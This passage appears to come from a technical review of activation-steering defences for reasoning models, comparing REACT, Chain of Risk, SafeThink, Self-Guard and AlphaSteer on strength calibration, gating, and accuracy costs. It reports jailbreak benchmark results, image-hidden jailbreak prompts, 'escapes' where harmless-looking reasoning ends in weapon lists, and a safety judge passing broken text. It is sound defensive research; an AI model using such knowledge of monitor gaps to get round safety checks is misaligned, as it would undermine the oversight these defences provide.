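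In the 7B model, the window of eight had the best safety score, with 3 unsafe outputs against 8 for the single edit. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found repetitive, broken or off-topic text, so they rejected the setting. The judge model had scored this text as safe because it contained nothing anyone could use to do harm.

The earlier inference about the last layer helps explain the gibberish. Each edit in the window can change only the next token, so a window of eight pushes eight tokens in a row toward whatever vocabulary the vectors promote. This is likely to cause repetition, especially with an edit this large.

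These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that an edit at a generated token works very well, but the two experiments differ in several important ways.

*Number of edits.* The ablation in *Chain of Risk* compares one edit at the prompt boundary with two or more after it, but doesn't test a single edit at a generated token. Its poor results show that repeating an edit makes results worse, but don't show that generated tokens are the wrong place to edit.

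Zhang and colleagues took their direction from t2, a thinking token, and optimised it on the text that follows. The vectors in *Chain of Risk* come from prompt tokens. Its appendix describes averaging over eight of them, but one passage places these at the start of the prompt and another at the end. To get the safe examples, the researchers showed the model a judge's explanation of what was wrong with each unsafe output, asked it to rewrite the output, and took the hidden states from those runs. The vectors may therefore partly represent the presence of that explanation, much as Self-Guard's vector includes everything its reminders change. There is no particular reason to expect a vector made this way to work well on the fifth word of a chain of thought.

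One study makes a moderate edit in the middle of the network, and the other makes a very large edit at the end.

With 20 prompts, one changed output moves the rate by five points, so the difference between 3 and 6 unsafe outputs could easily be chance. The difference between 3 and 14 is almost certainly too large to be chance, so the harm from the longest window in the 1.5B model is probably real.

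The two papers' results together favour a single edit over repeated ones, but neither paper includes a test of a small vector at several consecutive tokens, which might work better.

There is less evidence for steering at every token. Arditi and colleagues did it in chat models, whose refusals last only a sentence or two. The closest test in a reasoning model is Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of CAST to the 8B distillation. Once CAST flags a request, it edits several layers continuously. It made fewer StrongREJECT outputs safe than the single edit at t2 did, but it also uses a different direction and different layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of continuous editing. It does show that steering many tokens isn't automatically better. If about 98% of the single edit's effect comes from one early word, most later edits would add little and still disturb the reasoning.

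### Steering near the end of thinking

The refusal cliff found by Yin and colleagues is the main reason to consider a late edit, since the signal they measured drops just before the answer. They intervened there by switching off attention heads or cutting the thinking short, not by adding a vector. The fixed-direction sweep stops at t8, which is still in the first sentence of a chain that may run to hundreds of tokens.

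A successful late edit would also leave the chain unchanged. *Chain of Risk* defines a leak as an output whose reasoning is seriously unsafe but whose answer is not. On about 41,000 prompts, 0.84% of outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were leaks, as were 3.05% of those from DeepMath-Zero-7B, another small open reasoning model. If both the chain and the answer would have been unsafe, a perfect edit at the closing tag turns the output into a leak. That may be acceptable to a company that never shows the chain or passes it to other software, but it doesn't help one that does.

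The opposite failure is a reason to edit late. An escape, in the paper's terminology, is an output whose reasoning looks harmless but whose answer is unsafe. In one example, the model was asked for recipes that could exist in a video game, reasoned innocently about the game's setting, and then listed weapons. Escapes made up 0.79% of the 7B distillation's outputs and 1.69% of the 1.5B distillation's, about as many as leaks. Improving the start of the chain may not prevent escapes, because the reasoning already looks harmless. Steering once early and once at the closing tag would in principle address both leaks and escapes, and would be worth trying on a model with a large refusal cliff.

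### Inserting words instead of vectors

If changing one word produces most of the effect, the natural alternative to activation steering is inserting text. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that steers only with text. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 in the main experiments, scores each reasoning step as the model produces it. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and lets the model try again.

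To find out how many reasoning steps need the phrase, the researchers allowed it only within the first $m$ steps and varied $m$. In all three combinations of model and jailbreak benchmark they used, the attack success rate fell steeply within the first three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. They attribute this to the early steps setting the intent and plan that later steps elaborate.

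The researchers tested the method on six open models that reason about images as well as text, using prompts designed to get past refusals, some of them hidden in pictures. LlamaV-o1's attack success rate on the JailbreakV-28K benchmark fell from 63.33% to 5.74%, and R1-Onevision's on the Hades benchmark fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The scoring was strict, since an attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful in its reasoning or its answer. Average accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, fell only from 63.51% to 63.46%, and each response took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds longer. The results look a little better than they should because the researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks on which they then tested it.

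A "step" is much longer than a token. When Zhang and colleagues adapted SafeThink to their 8B model, they allowed up to 256 tokens per step, so three steps can cover several hundred tokens. Steering with words therefore seems to work long after t5, by which point a single vector had lost most of its effect. This may be because a sentence stays in the text, where every later token can attend to it, while the vector's direct influence faded within a token or two.

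The choice of words matters more in SafeThink than in the forced-opening experiment. Ghosal and colleagues found that phrases that don't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", didn't bring the reasoning back above the safety threshold, yet "First," alone greatly improved the 8B distillation in the earlier experiment. These results can both be right, because a neutral opening replaces the model's habitual start on a plainly worded harmful request, before the model has committed itself. SafeThink's phrase comes after the model has proposed an unsafe step, often in response to a jailbreak, and by then it probably takes an explicit reminder to change course.

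Sampling more often does not replace inserting the phrase. On Hades, Ghosal and colleagues let the model propose up to 20 versions of the next step and kept the one that scored safest, but even that one stayed below the safety threshold. With the phrase inserted, two samples were enough to reach it. Safe continuations existed, but the model was very unlikely to produce them without a change to the text.

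Zhang and colleagues compared activation steering directly with their adaptation of SafeThink on the 8B distillation. SafeThink produced 88.0% safe outputs on StrongREJECT, against 79.9% for the vector at t2, and 80.5% against 74.5% on the other harmful set. The two methods refused harmless requests at about the same rate. The test favored SafeThink in one respect, because the classifier that triggers its corrections also judged the results. SafeThink also needed far more computation. Over 3,669 requests, it called the classifier 15,810 times and attempted 4,803 corrections, with a second 8-billion-parameter model loaded alongside the first. The vector needed one check on the hidden state and at most one addition per request.

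Much of that overhead comes from the monitor, not the text. A fixed opening adds no overhead and needs neither a monitor nor access to activations, and on StrongREJECT "First, let me think." did about as well as the vector. Forcing "the" after "Okay, so" would presumably do about as well, since the token-only version did. Text therefore looks like a workable replacement for the vector when the goal is to make this model safer on plainly harmful prompts.

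Steering activations still has some advantages over inserting text. The training procedure automatically found the change from "I" to "the", which few people would have guessed. The steered model also writes the new word itself, so the chain reads normally and contains no inserted phrase that might confuse a user or a monitoring tool. A defender with access to hidden states can use the model's representation of the request to decide whether to intervene, though the same check could trigger an inserted word instead.

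Zhang and colleagues tested the neutral openings and the swapped word only on harmful requests, so the effects of either on harmless requests or a long piece of mathematics are unknown. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the vector adds. In an afternoon, a defender can test the vector against a neutral opening, a forced first word and a short safety phrase on both harmful and harmless requests, and keep it only if it does better than all three.

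## Setting the strength without damaging the reasoning

A defender who keeps the vector has to choose its length. If it is too short, the model keeps answering harmful requests, and if it is too long, the model may reason badly about everything else. Papers usually report this choice as a single number, the steering strength α. The values used on reasoning models range from 0.2 to 12, but they can't be compared with one another.

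### Why the same α means different things

The strength multiplies a vector, and each method starts from a vector of a different length. Self-Guard takes the shift that its safety reminders cause and multiplies it by 0.3 or 0.5. REACT multiplies a learned vector by 1, 8 or 12, depending on the model. *Chain of Risk* starts from vectors of length 1 and multiplies them by 2 and by the length of the request's hidden state. That last factor is missing from the paper's main formula and appears only in its appendix, so a reader who implemented the printed formula would add a far smaller vector.

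Models differ in how long their hidden states are and how strongly they react to a change. Zhang and colleagues added a vector of length 11.2 to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and one of length 52.1 to Qwen3-8B. They chose the second length using development prompts.

The relative perturbation removes the difference in lengths. For REACT it is

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\lVert \alpha\,\delta \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert h_{t_2} \rVert},$$

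where δ is the learned vector and the average covers the hidden states at t2 in all 340 training trajectories. The cap on this ratio is 0.55.

Suppose that a model's vector has length 3 and its hidden states have an average length of 60. With α = 8, the added vector has length 24, so the relative perturbation is 24/60 = 0.40, which is under the cap. With α = 12, it is 36/60 = 0.60, which is over the cap. If another model's vector has length 10 and its hidden states have an average length of 20, α = 1 already gives 0.50, and α = 8 makes the added vector four times as long as the average hidden state.

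The same arithmetic explains REACT's larger numbers. An α of 8 can pass the cap on the 1.5B model only if the learned vector is at most 7% as long as a typical hidden state, and an α of 12 on the 7B model requires a vector under 5%. These high values of α go with short vectors and don't mean that the steering was more aggressive. This is what the reported settings amount to in relative terms:

| Setting | α | What α multiplies | Relative perturbation |
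|---|---|---|---|
| REACT, 1.5B Qwen distillation | 8 | learned vector | at most 0.55 |
| REACT, 7B Qwen distillation | 12 | learned vector | at most 0.55 |
| REACT, 8B Llama distillation | 1 | learned vector of length 11.2 | probably near 0.55 |
| *Chain of Risk*, one active principle | 2 | unit vector times state length | 2 |
| *Chain of Risk*, four active principles at right angles | 2 | sum of four such vectors | 4 |

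The value for the 8B model is inferred from Zhang and colleagues' statement that they chose the cap to match the size of the edit on that model.

Relative perturbation can also mislead when hidden states share a large component. In the two-entry example used earlier to explain difference in means, the ratio was about 0.4. If every hidden state gains a third entry that always equals 60, the states become about 60 long and the ratio drops to 0.04, but the edit still moves requests just as far from the answered group toward the refused one. Real hidden states can contain such a component, so two models can have the same relative perturbation and react very differently. The ratio is useful for ruling out absurdly large edits, but a defender still has to measure what the edit does.

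### REACT's calibration rule

Zhang and colleagues set the strength for their two smaller models without having either model generate text. They used the negative log-likelihood of existing chains, as they did when refining the vector.

1. Fix the direction and the layer.
2. Draw 128 safe and 128 unsafe trajectories from the 138 training pairs that the refinement did not use.
3. For each α on a grid chosen in advance, add αδ at t2 and measure the average negative log-likelihood of the chain that follows. Subtract the value for the unedited model. This gives a change for safe chains, $\Delta_s$, and a change for unsafe chains, $\Delta_u$.
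4. Reject any α whose relative perturbation exceeds 0.55, that makes the unsafe chains no less likely, or that raises $\Delta_u$ no more than $\Delta_s$. Also reject any α that raises the safe chains' negative log-likelihood by more than 2.5% of its original value.
5. From the values that remain, choose the one with the largest gap, $\Delta_u - \Delta_s$.

To apply the rule to the invented model, with its vector of length 3 and hidden states of length 60, suppose its safe chains start with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.80. The 2.5% limit then allows a rise of 0.020.

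| α | Relative perturbation | $\Delta_s$ | $\Delta_u$ | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.004 | +0.030 | 0.034 | allowed |
| 8 | 0.40 | +0.010 | +0.090 | 0.080 | allowed, and chosen |
| 10 | 0.50 | +0.030 | +0.150 | 0.120 | rejected, since safe chains suffer too much |
| 12 | 0.60 | +0.050 | +0.210 | 0.160 | rejected, since the edit is also over the cap |

The limits matter because the gap tends to keep growing as the vector gets longer. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this on the 8B model, using fixed text and three short versions of the t2 vector. The table shows the average change in the negative log-likelihood of the next token:

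| Length of added vector | Safe chains | Unsafe chains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.126 | +0.021 | 0.147 |
| 1 | −0.213 | +0.101 | 0.314 |
| 2 | −0.119 | +0.605 | 0.724 |

By length 2, the vector's benefit to safe chains has started to shrink, but the gap has more than doubled because unsafe chains have become much less likely. A rule based only on the gap would choose the longest vector on the grid.

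Calibration set α to 8 for the 1.5B model and 12 for the 7B model. The 8B model's α of 1 came from an early pilot instead. The 0.55 cap used for the other two models is based on the size of that edit, which had already worked in the 8B model. No experiment shows that reasoning starts to break down above the cap or that it is unharmed below it.

The 2.5% limit only partly protects the model's reasoning. The safe chains are responses to harmful requests, so the limit restricts how far the edit can disturb a refusal but doesn't test whether the model can still do mathematics.

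Averaging over the chain also makes the limit loose for a single edit. Suppose a safe chain has 400 tokens and an average negative log-likelihood of 0.80. The limit allows that average to rise by 0.020, which is a total rise of 8 over the chain. If the vector directly affects only the next token, as the measurements with a weaker vector suggest, that token could become about 3,000 times less likely and the edit would still pass. The limit mainly catches edits that keep disturbing the text long after they are applied.

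### More strength stops helping on the 8B model

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength while the 8B model generated freely. They halved and doubled the usual vector and steered every request, with three runs at each setting:

| Strength relative to the usual vector | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on the SORRY-Bench-derived set |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28.94% | 48.74% |
| Half | 76.56% | 74.22% |
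| Usual | 78.39% | 74.89% |
| Double | 79.73% | 74.96% |

Half the usual strength gives nearly all of the gain. Quadrupling that strength adds 3.2 points on one set and 0.7 on the other, about as much as results vary between runs.

We would expect a plateau like this if the vector works by changing a single word. Suppose the model scores "I" 3 units above "the" at the deciding token, which gives "the" a probability of about 5%. If half-strength steering adds 6 units to "the", its probability rises to about 95%. If full strength adds 12, the probability rises to 99.99%, so extra strength can do little more for safety once the word has changed.

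In the earlier comparison with the plain difference in means, only the refined vector reached this plateau at half length. If the usual edit on this model is near the cap, halving the length lowers the relative perturbation to roughly 0.27. The best argument for refining the vector is that a shorter one should leave more of the hidden state intact. But the sweep used only harmful prompts, so it is unknown whether the half-length edit disrupts a long derivation less.

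### A narrow peak in Chain of Risk

*Chain of Risk* tested strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on the 1.5B and 7B Qwen distillations. Values below 2 had little or no effect. A strength of 2 gave the large drops seen in the layer comparison, and at 2.5 the drops were smaller in both models. The paper suggests that too strong an edit moves the hidden state away from the useful direction.

The shape of this curve fits the earlier inference that this edit can change only the first generated token. A weak edit may leave that token unchanged, a stronger one replaces it, and an even stronger one may promote a word that has more to do with the vector's length than with safety. This would produce a threshold followed by unpredictable changes, unlike the plateau in REACT's sweep.

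The evidence for a peak at exactly 2 is weak, because each setting was tested on only 20 prompts and 2 was the best of six. With the 1.5B model, steering removed three quarters of the unsafe outputs on the 20 prompts, but on about 2,000 held-out prompts it removed only 29% of the unsafe reasoning traces (551 to 390) and 17% of the unsafe answers (587 to 489). The two tests scored safety somewhat differently, which may account for part of the gap.

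The two methods also control the size of the edit differently. REACT caps the ratio for an average state, while *Chain of Risk* makes the edit proportional to each request's own hidden state, so long and short states get the same relative push. This is a sensible way to handle variation between requests, and it removes most of the reason to change α with the model's size. But the method adds up the vectors of all active principles without limiting the total.

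After such an edit, the model rescales the state before using it. If the added vector is at right angles to the state and $r$ is the relative perturbation, the original state keeps this fraction of its influence:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

At REACT's cap of 0.55, the fraction is 0.88. It falls to 0.45 at 2 and 0.24 at 4. At 4, most of what the last layer passes on is the steering vector, whatever the request was about.

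The size of the edit may also explain why steering with all twenty principles at once did so badly. *Chain of Risk* attributes the result to interference from irrelevant directions. But twenty unit vectors at right angles to each other have a combined length of about 4.5, so if α stayed at 2, the edit was about nine times as long as the hidden state. The loss at α = 2.5 suggests that size alone can undo the gain. Scaling the sum of all twenty directions and the sum of the selected ones to the same length would show whether choosing principles matters.

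### What steering costs in accuracy

*Chain of Risk* measured accuracy before and after steering on the standard benchmarks BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects).

| Model | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average | Share of average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.6 → 38.4 | 74.5 → 75.2 | 37.6 → 35.1 | 55.2 → 49.6 | 90% |
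| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.4 → 90.4 | 73.4 → 77.0 | 55.5 → 50.6 | 74.4 → 72.7 | 97.7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 88.8 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 57.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 | 63.0 → 54.4 | 86% |

The paper highlights that the 7B distillation retained 97.7% of its accuracy. That figure includes a 3.6-point gain on GSM8K, which offsets losses on BBH and MMLU. On those two benchmarks alone, the model retained about 94%.

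The other two models did worse. The 1.5B distillation lost 15.2 points on BBH, more than a quarter of its original score. MiMo's scores fell on every benchmark, and its steered MMLU score of 21.3% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of its outputs probably contained no usable answer.

The researchers applied the same strength to all three models but had run the sweep only on the two DeepSeek distillations. MiMo, which was not in the sweep, kept the smallest share of its accuracy. Scaling the edits by hidden-state length made them comparable in size, but the models still reacted differently.

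It would also be surprising if an edit that changes only the first generated token caused losses this large, including 13 points on school maths, so the code may edit an earlier layer than the paper describes.

### AlphaSteer and Self-Guard on harder mathematics

Zheng and colleagues tested reasoning on harder material. AIME is a competition exam for strong secondary-school students, MATH is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

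| Benchmark | No defence | AlphaSteer | Reminders only | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.733 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| MATH | 0.922 | 0.658 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| GPQA | 0.530 | 0.272 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.722 | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.708 |

AlphaSteer cut the model's score by 29% on MATH and 68% on AIME, and left its GPQA score close to the 25% expected from guessing. MATH scores also fell on the other two sizes of Qwen3, from 0.896 to 0.734 on the 4B model and from 0.928 to 0.734 on the 14B model.

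On the two smaller models, these losses came with almost no improvement in safety, so adjusting the strength would probably not have made the method work. A weaker edit might have preserved their mathematical performance, but it would have had even less effect on how they handled harmful requests.

The result is surprising because AlphaSteer is designed to spare harmless requests. It uses a sample of harmless prompts to learn which hidden states to protect, and a competition problem may produce states unlike any in that sample. This could explain the result, but the published scores don't establish the cause.

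Self-Guard's vector did much less damage. Compared with the reminders alone, which is again the fair baseline, it never lowered a score by more than 3.4 points across the three models and four benchmarks, and it raised the two larger models' scores on GPQA. At strengths of 0.3 and 0.5, Self-Guard adds a fraction of the shift that reading the reminders already causes in the model. The steered state may therefore stay close to states that ordinary text can produce, which would explain why the vector does little damage to reasoning.

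Changing the weights can also reduce accuracy. In the same tests, SafeKey, a method that fine-tunes the model for safety, lowered the 4B model's score from 0.896 to 0.766 on MATH and from 0.733 to 0.333 on AIME. The 14B model lost almost no accuracy. A defender who rejects steering because it harms mathematics should therefore test the alternatives on a model of the same size.

Steering with the harmfulness vector at high strength also did damage in a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Across the four open models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, intervening on refusal reduced general ability by about 5% to 30% in relative terms.

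### How the damage shows

An accuracy score shows that something went wrong, but the text of the chain usually gives a better clue to what it was. A defender can check the text for several symptoms while choosing the strength.

Repetition is the easiest failure to spot because the model writes the same phrase or step over and over. Drift is harder to spot because each sentence still reads well even though the reasoning no longer addresses the question. Both appeared when *Chain of Risk* steered eight tokens in a row, and the safety judge approved the broken text. A safety score therefore can't be the only check on steering strength.

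A reasoning chain can also fail to end. Zhang and colleagues count an output as invalid unless it has a closed chain followed by an answer. They tested an adaptation of SafeSwitch. When probes detect risk, this method replaces the model's output layer with one trained to refuse. The adaptation produced 43 invalid outputs out of 819 on StrongREJECT and 109 out of 1,350 on the other harmful set. Of these 152 outputs, 150 had reached the maximum length. REACT produced two invalid outputs across both sets.

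Counting unfinished chains on harmful requests can hide damage to the model's reasoning, because refusals are short. A model that refuses more often finishes more often, even if it has become worse at reasoning at length. Steering every request at t2 cut the share of invalid StrongREJECT outputs from the 1.5B model from 15.75% to 3.30%. The share also fell on 500 ordinary harmless instructions, from 7.6% to 3.2%, but part of that drop may come from harmless requests that the steered model now refuses.

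Chain length is worth recording for the same reason, but the average can hide failures. Suppose a model normally uses 1,000 tokens on each of 100 maths problems. After steering, ten chains stop after 100 tokens with a refusal, ten ramble for 1,900, and the rest are unchanged. The average is still 1,000. Plotting the individual lengths, or counting the chains that became much shorter or longer, would reveal both failures.

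### Why short benchmarks can miss it

GSM8K problems take a few steps of arithmetic, while an AIME problem may need a long argument in which each step depends on earlier ones, so small disturbances add up. If steering gives each step an extra 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake, the model loses about 2.5% of its accuracy on five-step solutions and about 39% on hundred-step solutions. Reasoning models catch some of their own errors, so the real loss should grow more slowly with length, unless steering also makes them check their work less.

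The AlphaSteer results partly fit this pattern. Scores fell far more on the harder of the two maths benchmarks, and by only 12% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. But answers to harder problems are also easier to tip from right to wrong for reasons other than the length of the chain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In *Chain of Risk*, steering raised both DeepSeek distillations' scores on GSM8K but lowered their scores on BBH and MMLU, so testing on GSM8K alone would have been misleading. The token limit may be part of the explanation. The steering experiments allowed at most 2,048 new tokens, and if the accuracy tests used the same limit, a chain that needed more would have counted as wrong with or without steering. Steering that shortened the chains could then raise the score by letting more of them finish, even if it made the reasoning worse. Steering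 can also lower GSM8K scores, as it did for MiMo, which lost 13.3 points.

REACT's evidence is even weaker here, because Zhang and colleagues tested no mathematics or code. Their harmless set contains only instructions of 4 to 19 words, such as requests to write, explain or rewrite something. On these, their adaptation of AlphaSteer scored 92.05 out of 100 for usefulness, against 91.96 for the unedited model. In the other team's tests, AlphaSteer cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score to less than a third. The two teams used different models and may have used different strengths, so the results don't contradict each other. But short instructions were very unlikely to reveal a failure in long derivations.

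The risk of compounding errors depends on the number of edits. The example assumes that steering disturbs every step, as a vector added throughout the chain would. A single edit at t2 works almost entirely by changing one opening word. The damage may be small because the new word is an ordinary one, but nobody has tried this on a long maths problem.

A strength sweep should therefore test each candidate strength on both long problems and harmful requests, with a token limit high enough for the unsteered model to finish. Such sweeps take more computation than REACT's likelihood test. When Zhang and colleagues chose strengths for CAST and AlphaSteer by letting the model generate, each search took 1,260 outputs on ordinary requests.

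Benchmarks that require long reasoning also tend to be small. The AIME set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a score near 73% has a standard error of about 8 points. Self-Guard's drop from 0.800 to 0.733 on the 14B model is only two problems and could easily be chance, while AlphaSteer's drop from 24 correct answers to 7 could not. To detect a moderate loss, a defender would need to sample each problem many times at every steering strength, or use a larger set such as MATH, where ten extra mistakes lower the score by two points.

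## Steering harmful requests and leaving the rest alone

If a defender steers only harmful requests, the model handles mathematics and ordinary questions exactly as it would without the edit, and the strength of the steering vector matters much less. The results then depend on how accurately a gate identifies harmful requests, since any it misses go unprotected and any harmless request it flags by mistake gets the full edit.

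### REACT's linear gate

Zhang and colleagues trained their gate separately from the steering direction, on 900 prompts. Half of them ask directly for something harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts. The model begins its chain of thought on each prompt, and the researchers record the unedited hidden state at t2. On 720 of the prompts they compute the average harmful state $\mu_D$, the average harmless state $\mu_N$ and the average of all the states, $c$. The gate is then

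$$w = \frac{\mu_D - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_D - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(h) = (h - c)^\top w, \qquad \text{steer if } s(h) \ge \tau.$$

The score $s$ measures how far a state lies from the middle toward the harmful side. Zhang and colleagues used the other 180 prompts, 90 harmful and 90 harmless, to set the threshold $\tau$. They considered only thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the harmless prompts (four prompts) and chose the one that flagged the most harmful prompts. On the 8B model, the threshold was −1.16, which flagged 87 harmful prompts and four harmless ones.

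With a negative threshold, the gate steers some requests on the harmless side of the middle. The two-entry example used earlier to explain difference in means shows why this can be sensible, with its refused requests as the harmful group and its answered requests as the harmless group. The middle projects to 5.9 and the new harmful request to 4.8, so the request scores −1.1, and a threshold of 0 would leave it unsteered. The three harmless requests score between −2.3 and −2.7, so with a threshold of −2 the gate steers the harmful request and none of the harmless ones.

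To measure how much steering degrades responses to harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues tested 500 short, ordinary instructions and had GPT-4o-mini score the responses for refusal and for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The 8B figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from a single run.

| Model | Refused, unedited | Refused, no gate | Refused, with gate | Useful, unedited | Useful, no gate | Useful, with gate |
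|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.20% | 14.60% | 7.20% | 79.30 | 73.80 | 79.25 |
| 7B | 9.00% | 15.80% | 9.00% | 87.23 | 81.35 | 87.23 |
| 8B | 5.33% | 10.67% | 5.40% | 91.96 | 87.35 | 91.86 |

Steering every request raised the 8B model's refusals from 80 to 160 across 1,500 outputs, and adding the gate brought them down to 81. The gate fired on 70 outputs, and the other 1,430 were identical, token for token, to the unedited model's.

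A refusal rate of 5% on ordinary instructions seems high for an unedited model. Part of the reason may be that 173 of the 500 instructions refer to text missing from the prompt, such as a request to rewrite "the following sentence". A judge could easily score a reply that asks for the missing text as a refusal. Every version of the model received the same prompts, so the comparison between them still holds.

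The 5% limit on false triggers was looser than it needed to be. When Zhang and colleagues tightened it to 1%, the share of the 500 instructions that triggered the gate fell from 4.67% to 0.73%, while the safe share on both harmful sets and the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed the same. The difference matters in deployment because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and the gate catches nearly all of them. In a million requests, it would steer about 1,000 harmful ones under either limit, but it would also steer about 47,000 harmless ones with the looser limit and 7,000 with the tighter one. The tighter limit is clearly better for prompts like these, though the unchanged results also suggest that almost none of the harmful test prompts scored close to the threshold. The choice would probably be harder with less obviously harmful requests.

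### What a gate at the third token can detect

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of gate at each of the first five thinking tokens. The table shows the share of the 90 harmful development prompts that each gate caught while staying within the 5% limit.

| Position | 1.5B | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 81.1% | 94.4% | 60.0% |
| t1 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| t2 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 96.7% |
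| t3 | 63.3% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| t4 | 18.9% | 38.9% | 32.2% |

By t4 the gate is useless in all three models, although a probe for unsafe outcomes worked better at t4 than at t2. The gate separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while the probe predicts how a particular chain will end. By t4 the model has begun to choose its own words, and the last word it wrote may affect the hidden state more than whether the request is harmful. A trained probe can learn to ignore that variation, but the gate can't, because it only projects onto the difference between two averages.

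In the 8B model, a gate at t2 is almost equivalent to a gate on the prompt. The model opens nearly every chain on StrongREJECT with the same three tokens, so its states at t2 differ mainly because the prompts differ. In a single run, Zhang and colleagues moved the gate to the prompt but kept the edit at t2. Safety was about the same, and false triggers on harmless instructions fell from 4.60% to 0.80%. A defender who wants this kind of gate may as well apply it to the prompt.

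Neither version can detect harm that first appears later in the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts for which one chain leads to a refusal and another to a full answer, and a gate that depends only on the prompt treats both chains alike. This is not a problem if the gate fires, because the edit then applies to both. The danger is in requests that look innocent, such as the one for video-game recipes that ended in a list of weapons, because the state at t2 may not indicate where the answer is going.

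### A separate test for each principle

*Chain of Risk* runs a gate for each of its twenty safety principles. For principle $k$, it compares the distances from the request's hidden state to the two averages:

$$g_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - \mu_k^{\text{safe}} \rVert - \lVert h(x) - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert$$

If $g_k$ is above a margin $\delta$, the method adds the vector for that principle. The researchers set $\delta$ to 0, so a principle becomes active whenever the state is closer to the unsafe average. Squaring both distances and subtracting gives an equivalent condition:

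$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_k^{\text{safe}} + \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}})\right)^\top (\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_k^{\text{safe}}) > 0$$

*Chain of Risk* uses the same projection as REACT but fixes the threshold at the midpoint. It never counts false triggers, which REACT does to choose its threshold.

If each of the twenty tests wrongly fired on 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, 64% of harmless requests would set off at least one. The real tests are surely correlated because the principles overlap, so the share would be lower than 64%, but still above 5%. Each false trigger adds a vector twice as long as the hidden state, which may be one reason accuracy fell on some of the standard benchmarks.

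The choice of examples makes this worse. The safe examples are rewrites of unsafe outputs, so both averages come from the same prompts and neither includes harmless requests. Nothing therefore ensures that the gate treats a maths problem as safe. A defender could fix this by running ordinary questions and maths problems through the gate and raising $\delta$ until few of them trigger it.

An ablation removed the gate and added all twenty vectors to every prompt. On the 1.5B model, 12 of 20 prompts led to unsafe output without steering, 3 with gated steering and 11 with all the vectors on, so steering cut the unsafe rate by 0.45 with the gate and 0.05 without it. On the 7B model the counts were 16, 8 and 11, and the cuts were 0.40 and 0.25. The 7B difference is only three prompts, and the average severity scores were nearly equal (2.75 with the gate and 2.90 without, on a scale from 1 to 5).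 The 1.5B difference is too large to be chance, but much of it may come from how large the ungated edit is.

The ablation also used prompts that mostly drew unsafe output, so it measures whether the gate helps steering work on harmful requests, not whether it leaves harmless ones alone. The only evidence about harmless requests comes from the accuracy benchmarks, which don't test for unnecessary refusals.

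### AlphaSteer's map

A gate makes a yes-or-no decision. AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues, has no gate and computes a different edit for each hidden state by multiplying the state by a learned matrix:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should map the state of a harmless prompt to roughly zero and the state of a harmful prompt to the refusal vector $r$. The steering strength is $\lambda$.

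Steering can change harmful states and leave harmless ones alone if the harmful states extend in directions that the harmless ones don't use. Suppose that hidden states have three entries and that the third is always 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. Let the matrix $\Delta$ compute the edit by multiplying $r$ by half of the third entry. The harmless state (5, 1, 0) gets an edit of zero, and the harmful state (4, 3, 2) gets exactly $r$. The third axis is the null space of the harmless states, meaning the set of directions in which they have no component. If the edit depends only on a state's components in those directions, harmless states stay unchanged however strong the steering is.

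Sheng and colleagues build the matrix in four steps:

1. Record the last-token hidden states of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$.
2. Find the directions in which these states barely extend, which are the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with eigenvalues near zero. Collect them as the columns of $\hat U$.
3. Form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$, which keeps only the part of a state that lies along those directions.
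4. Use regularised least squares to find a matrix $\tilde\Delta$ that turns the projected states of harmful prompts into $r$, and set $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

In practice, few directions are completely empty, so the method treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. The protection is therefore approximate and depends on the sample of harmless prompts. In the example, a harmless maths problem with the state (5, 1, 0.5) would receive a quarter of $r$, whereas a gate would add either all of $r$ or none of it.

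The constraint can also limit safety gains. If harmful requests differ from harmless ones mainly along directions that harmless prompts also use, the projection removes most of the difference and leaves little to steer with. This could explain why AlphaSteer barely changed the safety of the smaller Qwen3 models and the 8B distillation, though nobody has measured how much of the difference remains after the projection in those models. Sheng and colleagues developed the method on chat models and say its effect on large reasoning models is unknown.

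### Borderline questions and mathematics

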